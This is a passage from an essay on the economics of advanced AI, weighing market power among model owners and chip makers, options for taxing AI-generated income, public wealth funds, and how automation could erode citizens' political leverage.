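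Goldstein and Salib illustrate what competition could lead to with a hypothetical world economy of $672 trillion in 2045. Four AI companies have automated about 6 percent of it and take in $10 trillion each, but competition keeps their profit margins at 1 percent, about the same as grocery stores. Each company makes $100 billion a year in profit, a tiny share of the world economy, and most of the gain goes to everyone else.

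Investors seem to expect more than that. If such a company were worth twenty times its profits in 2045, or $2 trillion, an investor who wanted an 8 percent annual return would pay about $460 billion for it today. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Stock prices can be badly wrong, but this one is hard to reconcile with profit margins as low as a grocery store's.

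Nvidia, which supplies the chips, earned $65.3 billion in a single quarter on revenue of $115.8 billion, Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). That is 56 cents of profit on every dollar of sales, and nearly two-thirds of what each AI company in the 2045 scenario makes in a year. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips out of their analysis. They accept that a company elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the gains, but note that Google, AMD and Intel are trying to compete with Nvidia.

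Part of the running cost of 10 in the table at the start of this section is a chip maker's profit. A chip maker without rivals could raise that cost until it took most of the 50, no matter how many model owners there were or who owned the program.

For this reason, Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that it is a mistake to look at models alone. Several models may depend on the same chips or cloud company, and one company may own a cloud, a model and the office software through which people use it. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, want to stop Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from giving worse prices, speed or quality to customers whose applications compete with theirs. In the running example, a model owner could launch its own compound-ranking service and slow down the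 user's.

Others think the evidence does not yet support such worries. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* argues that lasting market power has still not appeared after several years of investigations and investment. That fairly describes the market for models so far, but not the whole industry, given Nvidia's margins.

Ownership rules could also turn a short technical lead into a lasting advantage. If a model owner is six months ahead, keeps its best model to itself and can patent what the model finds, those six months of discoveries may bring in income for up to twenty years, long after followers have caught up. If the discoveries enter the public domain or other companies can use them freely, the advantage fades as followers catch up. Fast followers therefore limit the price a model owner can charge for access much more than they limit how much it can own.

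Goldstein and Salib would leave the industry alone for now, because the hope of temporary profits drives companies to innovate, and a regulated monopoly would innovate less. This seems like a good argument against regulating prices while they are falling so quickly, but a less convincing reason to ignore who collects the profits.

### Moving income without moving title

A government can leave ownership unchanged and take some of the income. The figures below show the results of applying three policies to the program from the beginning of the section, assuming that users are companies and nobody avoids the tax.

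| Public revenue from | A single model owner, protected output | Competing model owners, protected output | Competing model owners, no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 40 percent tax on all profits | 20, from the model owner | 20, from users | 3, from users |
| A levy of 9 on each run | 9, from the model owner | 9, from users | 0, because nobody runs the agent |
| A public fund with 20 percent of the model owners' shares | 10 | 0 | 0 |

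The profit tax raises money whichever company ends up with the profit, and a company that keeps 60 percent of a gain still has a reason to make the program. But companies can move profits to low-tax countries, which is easy when the profits come from software and patents. A company that is making losses, like OpenAI, would pay nothing for now.

Computing is harder to hide than profit because data centers are large and use a lot of electricity. But a levy on computing is due whether or not a run earns anything. In the last column, it raises the cost from 10 to 19, more than the 18 that an unprotected program brings in, so the public loses a program worth 82 and collects no revenue. A levy on tokens has the same fault and would need constant adjustment as token prices fall. One dollar per million tokens would have added 10 percent to OpenAI's input price for o3 in April 2025 and 80 percent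 to the price of its successor that August. People who run downloaded models on their own machines would escape the levy unless someone metered their use.

Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, propose taxing the value that machines add. A ledger would attribute shares of each task's value to people, AI, robots, data and other capital. The company that benefits would pay a rate that rises if it replaces workers and falls if it trains them. The revenue would reduce payroll taxes and build up a public fund, which would pay dividends to citizens and help displaced workers. The proposal has not been implemented.

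Its weak point is how it divides value. One suggested method is the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. In the running example, neither the user's sentence nor the agent earns anything without the other. If they were the only two contributors, the Shapley value would credit each with $25,000 of the $50,000, so a company could halve its tax by having an employee type one line.

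Taxes on wealth or on the income from it are broader. Trammell and Patel think a steeply progressive, globally coordinated tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme after full automation. Without coordination, owners would build their next robot factories in low-tax countries. If capital earned 5 percent a year, an investor shifting new investment to a low-tax country would need about a decade to have twice as much there as in a high-tax one, but one year would be enough if capital earned 100 percent.

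Albrecht objects that a capital tax hurts workers as long as people still work for wages. If savers insist on a 5 percent return after tax, then under a 50 percent tax on returns, a project must earn 10 percent before tax. Nobody builds the projects that would have earned 7 percent, so workers have less equipment and lower wages. A worldwide tax agreement would not help, because people could still save less.

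This objection is strongest for ordinary investment and much weaker for economic rent. A single model owner that makes 50 on a run costing 10 would still do the run if it kept only 30. So the case for heavy taxes on AI companies depends on how much market power they have, which is disputed. If Goldstein and Salib are right that competition will leave these companies with tiny margins, there won't be much rent to tax, and a government would have to look for the gains among the companies and consumers who use AI.

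Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, explains that under a much-cited theorem, the best capital tax is zero if it is set before anyone has become rich or decided how much to save. Once fortunes exist, taxing them cannot discourage the saving that created them, but people who see this happen may save less afterward. Korinek and Stiglitz are more hopeful, finding that under plausible conditions a government could compensate the losers from AI with taxes that do not distort anyone's choices.

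Among the alternatives Trammell and Patel discuss, a flat tax on consumption, paid out in equal sums to everyone, would not discourage saving, but it would not stop ownership from concentrating either. Taxes on land and other natural resources would not drive anything abroad, since land can't be moved, but they could raise at most about 5 percent of world income, which is all those resources earn. Trammell and Patel find taxing large inheritances more promising, since people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves.

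Public wealth funds and shares for citizens give people part of the capital itself. Alaska has long paid its residents dividends from a fund built on oil revenue. Syed and colleagues propose that companies receiving major public research grants, computing or contracts hand over 1 to 5 percent of their equity. With a fund that owned shares in many industries, the public would not have to predict whether model owners, chip makers or drug companies will profit most, as it would with a stake in OpenAI alone.

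The sums are still modest compared with wages. If all of Nvidia's $65.3 billion had been divided among the roughly 340 million people in the United States, each would have received about $190 for the quarter. A fund could replace wages only if income from capital grew enormously, which is also when people would need it. A government therefore has a reason to buy the shares early, before their price reflects that growth, but it would also bear the risk of a crash.

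If citizens received shares directly, some would sell them and spend the money, and in an economy without wages they could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel suggest that a government might have to limit how quickly people spend their capital. A public fund avoids this problem by paying out only part of its returns, but then politicians control the shares.

None of these policies automatically helps people in countries that own little capital. A dividend for Americans would not help a freelancer in Bangladesh who has lost clients to an American company's AI. People in any country can use public-domain output without a treaty, although richer countries will use it more. Syed and colleagues would let a country tax AI services partly according to how much people there use them, which would help countries that mostly import AI if they were willing to impose the tax.

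### Political power when nobody needs the workers

Each of these policies needs a government that wants to carry it out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people as taxpayers, soldiers, employees and customers. If AI replaces people in these roles, elections and laws may remain, but institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. People could lose influence gradually, even if no AI system seizes power.

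The argument is a problem for anyone who hopes to live on a public dividend. A state that taxes wages has an interest in healthy, educated workers, but one that gets its money from a few AI companies depends on those companies instead and may treat its citizens mainly as an expense. Some oil-rich governments already behave this way. Others, such as Norway's, do not, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs people to work.

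Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation. They argue that people get power from being able to cause serious damage as well as from being necessary for production, and that AI might spread the ability to cause damage more widely. Relying on this is uncomfortable, because a society in which many people can threaten a disaster gives its government a strong reason to watch them all, and AI would make the watching cheaper. Trammell and Patel also acknowledge that a ruler with a robot army would not need popular support to put down a revolt.

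Power over AI does not always follow income. Marciniak describes how a company can come to govern people privately through its terms of service and technical decisions. The danger is greatest when the service is important, the company is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can get them reviewed. A user could own every output and receive a generous dividend, and still lose their business because the model's owner closed their account. Rights to an explanation, an appeal and an easy move to another service would help that user more than a larger share of the profits.

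The form of public ownership also affects who controls AI companies. Shares without votes would pay the same dividends as shares with votes but give their holders no say in what the company does. If a state fund held a majority of the votes in the leading AI companies, the government would control both the army and the most capable AI, a worse concentration of power than the one public ownership was meant to fix. Spreading the votes among citizens would be safer, provided they couldn't sell them.

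If Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues are right, people will also win such rights more easily while employers and governments still need their work. A later government could cancel a dividend in one budget, but it would find it harder to confiscate shares that millions of voters already held in their own names.
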